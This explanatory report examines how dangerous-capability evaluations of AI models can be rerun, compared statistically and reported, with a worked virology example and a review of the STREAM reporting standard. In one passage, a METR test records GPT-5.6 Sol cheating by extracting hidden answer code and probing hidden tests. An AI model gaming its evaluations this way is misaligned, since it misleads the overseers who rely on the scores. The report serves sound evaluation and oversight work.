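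In this case, analysts re-examined stored transcripts after the original models had been superseded. They weren't complete outsiders, since Hong and colleagues thank two of them in the original paper, Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript and Jon Sanders for help with the study. The stored record is also incomplete. Claude's data came without a way to export files, so Hong and colleagues couldn't count the images that participants uploaded to it.

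#### What nobody can rerun

The trial cannot be rerun exactly. The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, then gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. A rerun would need all of these models, introduced on the same schedule. The developers never published the weights, and the participants used versions without safety classifiers, so the public interface wouldn't have been equivalent even in 2025. The original participants couldn't repeat the trial under the same conditions either, because they are no longer novices.

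Other researchers can replicate the trial with new participants and current models, and Active Site, which describes the 2025 result as a snapshot, has committed to repeating the method. If a new trial found a large benefit, the old result could still be correct, because both the models and people's skill at using them have changed. To separate these causes, the researchers would need a group that used the 2025 models, which only the developers could make available.

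A study with different tasks is even less like a rerun. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and in some cases experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. This doesn't contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, whose participants had to keep cells alive and produce a virus. A developer could cite either study to support a threshold claim, so the developer should say whether the threshold concerns computer tasks or laboratory work.

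## When a second run counts as the same result

Suppose a government institute obtains the virology developer's 200 questions, answer key and harness, along with access to the tested checkpoint. It reruns the test, and the model gets 113 questions right instead of 116. Hardly anyone would call that a failed reproduction. If the model got 132 right, its score would be 66%, above the threshold, and people would want to know what had gone wrong. The silver standard doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it requires every run to give the same result, which models on a company's servers rarely do.

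### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes the probability of every possible token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws an unlikely token. Fixing the random seed would make the draws repeat, but most commercial interfaces either don't let users set the seed or stop reproducing the same draws when the provider changes its infrastructure, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable models' reasoning is.

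Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't stop answers from varying between runs. Some reasoning models don't accept that setting at all, as *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

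The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

A model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token. To save time, the server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds the numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a tester's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which engineers often blame, plays no part when a model generates text. The same batch gives the same result every time. Fixing the seed therefore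 removes the randomness of sampling but not the effect of batching, a distinction that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also draws.

Most rounding differences are too small to change the output. Occasionally, though, two tokens are almost equally probable, and a tiny difference changes which one the model picks and continues from. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

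Two runs can word their answers differently and still get the same grade. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, reports six runs of a hosted model at temperature 0 in which the number of correct answers out of 1,540 varied by only 13, or 0.84 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine points. Reasoning models seem to vary most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. Published figures don't give the variation for a new test, so evaluators have to measure it.

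#### Exact repetition is possible but costs speed

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, soon gained a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's slowdown at about 34% and calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem.

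The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that a single request in deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests in its batch, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system generates tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in a fixed order and redoes the few that differ. It does this only for requests that need deterministic output, and they give evaluation and auditing as examples. A developer could reasonably offer such a mode to approved testers, who send few requests compared with the public.

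An outsider who holds the weights can switch on a deterministic mode without permission, but the hardware still has to match. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the rewritten routines behind this mode still give different results on different types of GPU, and proposes a version that gives the same results. *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying a provider's outputs, notes that a checker can test whether two outputs are equal when the model, software and device are all the same. Commercial services, however, often use several kinds of GPU at once.

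Exact repetition also has a drawback for safety testing. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six attempts out of ten. A deterministic run repeats the same attempt every time, so the score shows either complete success or complete failure. The six-in-ten rate is more useful because a person with bad intentions can ask ten times. Measuring that rate requires repeated attempts with different random draws.

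### Whether the interface still leads to the same model

A provider can change the model behind an interface without telling anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that this hinders reproducible research and invalidates benchmarks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that test AI), lists possible innocent causes: software bugs, wrongly configured prompt templates and quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. It warns that such problems are hard to detect from a total score and advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published results before they start.

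Researchers have developed more sensitive tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers open-weight models, so the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for harmless differences in how providers run a model, then counts the answers that are still suspiciously improbable. With a few hundred requests, it detected providers that used a different model for only 10% of their answers, and it raised no false alarms on 26 ordinary honest services.

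An auditor without access to a model's weights can use *KBF* (2026), which compares an official interface with a reseller's by asking harmless questions at the edge of what the model knows. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it never flagged a service as different from itself.

KBF treats the official interface as the trusted reference, but in a safety evaluation the official interface is what needs checking. The institute could instead save the model's answers to a few hundred harmless questions on the day of the test and ask the same questions before a rerun. If the answers had clearly changed, the rerun would not be a test of the same system. If they hadn't, the institute could be fairly confident that the system was the same, but not certain, because further training on virology might not change the answers to harmless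 questions. A dishonest provider might also recognise the questions and send them to the old model.

Once a developer retires a checkpoint, outsiders who relied on the interface can only regrade stored answers, if anyone kept them.

### Three conditions that have to match

Chance explains only some of the differences between two runs. If the checkpoint, the scoring rule or the harness has changed, the second run is a different test, even if it has the same name and tasks. Three evaluations from 2026 show how much each of these changes can affect the result.

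#### The checkpoint

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in six of ten.

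The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for the difference to be statistically significant. AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

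AISI had other reasons to call the newer checkpoint stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at it, the two simulations together give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would be more informative than counting complete successes.

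Ten attempts can't reliably distinguish these checkpoints, so outsiders can't count on the score to reveal that a developer has replaced one with the other. They need to know which one they are testing. An outsider who got six successes in ten attempts from the May checkpoint would have neither confirmed nor refuted the April result.

#### The scoring rule

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

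METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

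The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Running more attempts wouldn't remove the difference. Two evaluators with identical transcripts could report either number without making an arithmetic error, so before they compare results they have to agree on the rule, what counts as cheating and how to detect it. The treatment of refusals in the virology test raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

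#### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It tests general ability rather than dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing their contents.

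The two best scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but this hardly affects the comparison. At maximum effort, the first harness gave 62.7% and the second gave 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", the second harness still gave 96.7%.

OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Yet when Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's launch coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

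ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second score is usually more relevant to a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, since real users can have those features too. The virology test is probably less sensitive to this change, because if each question takes a single exchange, there is no earlier reasoning to lose.

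### How far apart two scores may be

Once these conditions match, the institute can check whether the two scores agree within a stated margin instead of requiring identical outputs. There is no official margin for it to adopt. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". But the statistical methods for comparing the scores are well established.

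The margin depends on whether the second run uses the same questions. NIST's statistical guidance, which its *New Report* introduced in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

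#### The two sources of variation

Let p be the score, n the number of questions and R the number of answers the model gives to each question. If every answer is right or wrong, the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question is p(1 − p). For the virology test that is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. It has two parts:

p(1 − p) = w + b

The within-question variance, w, measures how inconsistent the model is when it answers the same question repeatedly. It is 0 for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.25 for one it gets right half the time. For the whole test, w is the average over its questions. The between-question variance, b, measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions. If w is 0.08, b is about 0.164.

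The standard error of the developer's 58%, as an estimate for virology questions of this kind, is √(0.244 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the institute tests the same model on 200 fresh questions from the same population, both scores have this error. In 95% of cases the gap between them will be smaller than

1.96 × √(2(b + w/R) / n)

With one answer per question, this is 9.7 points.

If the institute uses the original questions, a hard question is equally hard in both runs, so b drops out. The margin becomes

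1.96 × √(2w / (nR))

which is 5.5 points with one answer per question. The table gives the margins when both the developer and the institute collect the same number of answers.

| Questions in the second run | One answer each | Five answers each |
|---|---|---|
| The original 200 | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 fresh ones | 9.7 points | 8.3 points |

Repeating the questions more than halves the margin for a rerun but reduces it only slightly for a test on fresh questions. If the developer ran each question only once and the institute ran each five times, the margin for the original questions would be 4.3 points, because the institute's repeats can't reduce the chance variation in the developer's single run.

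The International Network recommends several attempts per question, but treating the repeats as extra questions gives the wrong standard error. Five answers to each of 200 questions would be counted as 1,000 independent results, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct figure is 3.0 if the score is meant to describe questions of this kind in general, and 0.9 if it describes only these 200. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same mistake in a test of 16 models on 99 programming problems, where the resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which proposes a test for whether a model has deteriorated, also warns that treating repeats as independent gives unreliable p-values.

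#### How good is the assumption of 0.08?

Zhou's results suggest that a w of 0.08 is plausible. Unlimited repetition would have reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.71, depending on the model. The factor in the virology example is 1.49. At a score of 58%, Zhou's range corresponds to a w of about 0.01 to 0.10 and a margin of about 2 to 6 points for a single rerun of the same questions.

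Some other tests are noisier. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, ran each benchmark three times and found that nearly 90% of results varied by less than one point. But on one benchmark of 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. Those figures imply a w of about 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. With a w of 0.18, the margin for rerunning the virology questions once would be just over 8 points.

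The institute can estimate w itself by running the questions twice and halving the fraction whose grade changes. If w is 0.08, about 32 of the 200 grades will change, roughly half in each direction. A faithful rerun can therefore differ from the original on dozens of questions and still produce nearly the same total. Zhou considers two or three runs enough to estimate the two kinds of variance.

These formulas assume that chance affects each answer separately. But a broken search tool or a badly configured server affects many answers at once, and asking the questions again on the same day would repeat the problem.

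#### A gap of eight points

Now suppose the second score is 66%, eight points above the developer's.

If the institute used the same questions, a difference of eight points is well outside the margin of 5.5, and the reproduction has failed. The institute should look for a difference in the checkpoint, safeguards, harness or grader. The developer or the institute may have made a mistake.

If the institute used fresh questions, the eight-point gap is within the margin of 9.7 points. It could easily have drawn a slightly easier set by chance. The second score is on the other side of the threshold, but that doesn't make the gap more surprising.

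This shouldn't reassure the developer much. Its original score had a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 65%, so the model was only just below the threshold. Across both sets of questions, the model answered 248 of 400 correctly, or 62%, with an interval from about 57% to 67%. The two results are compatible, but together they no longer support the claim that the model is below 65% on questions of this kind.

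#### Agreement needs its own test

A gap within the margin is weak evidence of agreement if the rerun was small. If the rerun used only 20 of the original questions, the margin would be about 17.5 points, so a careless tester could get a score 15 points away from the original and still count it as the same result.

*M-GATE* uses a stricter method to decide whether scores at temperature 0 and at the default temperature are equivalent. It sets the largest acceptable difference at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats the scores as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The same limit would suit the virology test, because five points is smaller than the seven-point gap between the developer's score and the threshold.

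With one answer per question, the confidence interval extends 4.7 points on either side of the observed difference. The two runs would pass only if their totals were identical, because one question is worth half a point. With five answers per question in both runs, the interval extends only 2.1 points, so the scores could differ by up to 2.9. A test on 200 fresh questions could never pass, because the interval would extend about seven points even with five answers per question.

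### What access to the questions is worth

A comparison of two single runs is as precise with the original 200 questions as with about three times as many fresh ones. The ratio is p(1 − p) / w, or 0.244 / 0.08. Without shared questions, the developer and the institute would each need about 600 to get the same margin of 5.5 points. To match the 2.5-point margin from five repeats, they would each need about 3,000 questions with one answer per question.

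The institute can't reduce the margin below 6.8 points, however many new questions it writes, because the developer's score has a standard error of 3.5 points from the choice of 200 questions. The new questions would also have to be as difficult as the developer's. If the institute's virologists write harder ones, the score will fall for a reason that the margin doesn't cover.

Access to the questions also helps explain a discrepancy. Suppose the two runs give different grades on 32 questions, and the institute's run does better on 24 and worse on eight. If the runs differed only by chance, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. The institute could then read the answers from the developer's run to those 24 questions and might find, for example, that nearly all were refusals.

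For a new test, the best balance between questions and repeats depends on their costs. Zhou gives the most efficient number of answers per question as √((w × cost of a question) / (b × cost of an answer)). If writing and checking a virology question costs 100 times as much as one answer from the model, the formula gives about seven answers per question, although a few more or fewer make little difference. The formula covers only money, and somebody also has to keep each additional hazardous question secret.

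## What a written report can and cannot replace

The researchers who compared good reporting to a nutrition label meant that it informs readers but doesn't let them repeat the work. McCaslin and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that outsiders often can't rerun a dangerous-capability evaluation at all. Their STREAM standard, published in August 2025, lists what a developer must write down so that outsiders can still judge the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues accept that these details may not make replication possible.

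The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A shopper can use a nutrition label to reject a food with too much salt, but needs a laboratory to find out whether the label is true. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning to the AI industry, and the case supports both positions. Better reporting norms might have discouraged the fraud, but Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road, so they passed. The problem became known after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

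### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Its authors revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the virology developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability, which scores would be evidence for or against it, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how the grader worked |
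| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the active safeguards, and the methods for drawing out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected improvements, time for review before release, and disagreements |

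Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three criteria about graders apply to tests graded by people, and three different ones apply to tests graded by an AI model. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a test with one kind of grader.

Each criterion has a minimum and, in most cases, a further requirement for full credit. A report scores 0 if it misses the minimum, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 1 if it also contains all or most of the rest. Suppose the virology developer had picked its 200 questions from a set of 500. It would get half a point for reporting the 200, and a full point if it also reported the 500 and explained how it chose the 200. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion. They give half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

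Everything has to be in one document, so if a benchmark's paper includes human scores, a developer that uses the benchmark gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its own report. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, or for trials with human participants.

STREAM grades how well an evaluation is reported, not how well it was done, so a badly flawed evaluation can score full marks if the report lets readers see the flaws. For example, a developer that never compared its AI grader with human graders can still get the full point for that criterion by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe.

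### The details an outsider needs most

#### Model version and safeguards

A developer must state whether it tested the version it released. If it tested only other versions, it must also estimate the difference in capability to receive full credit, though a short description is enough because no established method exists.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an example of good practice. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints and presents results for the one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". This careful wording suggests that even an outside tester with privileged access relied on someone else's statement about which checkpoint it had.

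Sometimes a model is released without a report. In the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv describes accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro model, which OpenAI had released without a system card, did noticeably better. This single score, 78.3% on reading scientific figures, suggests that a report on one model can understate what a closely related model can do, though it isn't evidence of danger.

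The developer must also list the safeguards that were active and say whether testers tried to get around them, because this can decide the whole result. In one of SecureBio's tasks, the model had to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of DNA suppliers. A "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6 Sol, with neither filters nor trained refusals, got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, while the launch candidate refused the task. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training against refusals had damaged the other version. Developers should ideally test the model both with and without safeguards.

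#### Elicitation

To meet the minimum, a developer lists its methods, such as its prompting style and the tools the model had. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the developer designed the prompts, the limits on time and length, and any data it used for further training.

Developers disagree about how much of this should be public. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, recommends sharing elicitation details only within trusted networks because they could help people misuse models. Many of the experts it consulted wanted the details made public. As a compromise, the brief suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools. It also reports an argument for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, as the virology developer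 does, because such a claim needs outside review and the developer has already checked for the ability that would make the details dangerous.

A list of methods doesn't show whether they were good enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adjust a test between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader would learn more from this record than from the number of hours spent. If the last five changes to the prompt added nothing, the virology developer had probably run out of its own ideas, but if the last change added six points, it stopped too early.

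#### Runs, uncertainty and graders

STREAM requires a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* shows why with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% isn't clearly better. The developer should also say whether the interval is for accuracy on similar questions or only on those in the test.

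The report should also state how well the graders agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the virology developer's AI grader and a human expert agree on 92% of the answers, and each marks 58% as correct. If they had graded at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%. Kappa is therefore about 0.84, which most researchers would call excellent. But the 8% they disagree on can matter when a score is this close to the threshold, so a reader needs the number and direction of the disagreements as well as kappa.

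### Hazardous details

STREAM never requires a developer to publish dangerous material. It offers two substitutes, a redacted example and an attestation.

#### The redacted example

A developer must publish at least one question with a sample answer, but may black out major parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. In their example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol, that the hidden steps are about 600 words long, and that the question is at the 54th percentile of difficulty in its test.

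An example question would be far more informative than the words "virology questions". A reader could see, for instance, whether the 200 questions test textbook facts or the ability to troubleshoot a failed experiment. But the developer chooses the example, and a reader can't check whether it is typical. An independent party could draw the question at random with almost no effort. The Canadian guidance suggests metadata and possibly synthetic examples instead of hazardous ones. An invented question carries less risk, but it may be easier or harder than the real ones.

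#### The attestation

A developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive information if it gives that information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and this party provides an attestation. The rule's wording, "an attestation relevant to this information", would fit either of these statements about the virology test:

- "The institute has reviewed the answer key and has no concerns."
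- "Two of our virologists answered 50 randomly chosen questions without seeing the key. They then compared their answers with it and found no mistakes in the key."

A reader learns very little from the first statement, because a review could mean an afternoon's reading. The second lets the reader calculate how likely the check was to miss every mistake. If the key contained 14 mistakes, a random sample of 50 questions would miss them all about 1.5% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 22% of the time. Both figures assume that the virologists recognise a mistake when they see one. An attester should therefore state what it received, what it did and how much it checked.

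An attester sees only what the developer hands over, so even a careful one may never learn of an earlier run with a higher score. If it receives only documents, it also can't confirm which checkpoint was tested. Elicitation is even harder to check. An attester can confirm that the developer followed accepted practice, but somebody has to try better prompts to find out whether they would have raised the score.

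The attester's independence matters too. SecureBio has published rules for its own assessments, based partly on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators to which it belongs. It discloses whether a developer paid for the work and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is especially useful because readers can't judge the importance of redacted material they haven't seen.

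SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. Under STREAM, the attestation appears in the developer's report, so a developer that receives a critical statement could leave it out and accept a lower score.

### A report entry for the virology test

With these rules in mind, the virology developer might write:

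> This test measures whether the model can help a beginner rescue failed virology experiments. We regard a score of 65% or more as concerning. Four of our virologists wrote the 200 short-answer questions, and a fifth reviewed the answer key. A typical question reads: "A culture of [redacted] shows no [redacted] after 48 hours, although the controls look normal. What is the most likely cause?" We tested the version we released, with its content filters off. It refused 30 questions, which we counted as wrong. The model could search the web and had a standard prompt. A government institute has seen the prompt and confirms that it follows good practice. In one run, the model answered 116 questions correctly (58%, 95% confidence interval 51% to 65%). An AI model graded the answers, and two outside virologists agreed with it on 46 of the 50 they checked. Twelve virologists with internet access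 averaged 40% on the same questions.

The table lists eight possible faults in this evaluation. A reader could find four of them without any access to the artifacts.

| Fault | Visible? | What the entry shows | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threshold | Yes | No reason for 65%, although experts average 40% | The developer's reasons, and proof that it chose 65% before the test |
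| Too few runs | Yes | One run, and an interval that reaches the threshold | Several answers to each question, and more questions |
| Refusals counted as wrong | Yes | 116 correct out of 170 attempted, or 68% | A run with a version that doesn't refuse |
| Unreliable grader | Yes | Disagreement on four answers in 50 | Expert grading of all 200 answers |
| Wrong answer key | No | A colleague reviewed the key | Other virologists answering the questions |
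| Weak elicitation | No | Web search, and an endorsement of the prompt | An independent attempt with other prompts and tools |
| Untypical example | No | The developer's word that it is typical | A random draw by an outsider |
| Wrong checkpoint | No | The developer's word that it tested the released version | Access to both versions |

The visible faults are serious enough for a reader to reject the claim that the model is below the level of concern. Even if the developer is completely honest, nothing in the entry rules out the hidden faults. For example, the fifth virologist may have reviewed the key carefully and still missed 14 mistakes.

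The STREAM score would separate these faults poorly, and a reader who looked only at the total would miss the most important information in the entry. The entry would earn a full point for its uncertainty and number of runs, because it gives a labelled interval and states that there was only one run. It would also earn a full point for describing who wrote and reviewed the key, whether or not the key is right. It would get at most half a point for the threshold.

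A written report is therefore more useful for undermining a threshold claim than for establishing one. Reports are still valuable because most readers will never have access to anything else, and because a developer that must disclose running an evaluation only once may decide to run it more times.

### How real reports score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers graded each criterion independently, and all three researchers then settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

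| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, on biology research skills (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

No test in the table met 60% of its criteria, even counting criteria met only partly. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, so each company could have improved its reporting by copying the others. For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

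None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Developers have security or secrecy reasons to withhold the first two, and redaction and attestation could help with both. The lack of an example was especially unhelpful in Anthropic's report, which included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", because readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure.

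The o3 report shows how a single methodological detail can hide a clear improvement. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test as ordinary multiple choice, with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. But few readers could have guessed from the description that the format was the reason for the tie.

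These scores should be read with some caution. The three graders had all helped write STREAM, the companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues accept that other reasonable people might grade differently. They also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse. All three models are now several generations old, and in 2025 Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

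Coarser ratings cover more risks but are less useful for checking a result. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes some companies' reporting with phrases such as "High level of detail". The November edition names individual tests and methods, such as the use of "helpful-only" versions of a company's model. Readers can use either edition to find the right report, but they have to open that report to learn whether a result such as 58% came from one run or ten.

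### Other kinds of evaluation

Benchmarks are only part of the evidence behind a release. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, they made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. STREAM's first version covered only benchmarks, so it would have left out more than half of Anthropic's evaluations.

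McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves. Newer guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada already covers evaluations in every domain, not just biology, but has no scoring system. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming, which is a real danger with a 28-point checklist whose authors publish specimen answers.

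Trials with human participants need different information. STREAM's appendix offers provisional advice, such as to explain how the researchers chose the task and whether they consulted experts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that system cards give separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, along with confidence intervals. If beginners score 40% on the virology questions by themselves and 50% with the model's help, the model helps them. If the model alone scores 58%, that suggests the beginners sometimes rejected or misunderstood correct advice, and that people with more practice at using the model might gain more.

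## Controlled access to hazardous data and code

A mistake in the virology developer's answer key will stay hidden until someone outside the company reads the questions, and publishing them could be dangerous. The usual compromise is controlled access, in which whoever holds an artifact releases it only to approved people under stated conditions. Medical researchers have protected patients' privacy this way for years, but people have much less experience using it for material that is dangerous in itself. The best-documented attempt comes from a study of companies that make DNA to order.

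### The Paraphrase Project

DNA synthesis companies use screening software to catch orders for DNA that encodes toxins and other dangerous proteins. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the software still detected such proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. The software often missed them, so the team kept the problem confidential while the software's makers fixed it. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

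Fixing the software took far less time than publishing the study. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft says that the major screening platforms had a patch within two weeks and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Some of its advisers thought nobody should ever share such details, while others thought nobody could build defences without them.

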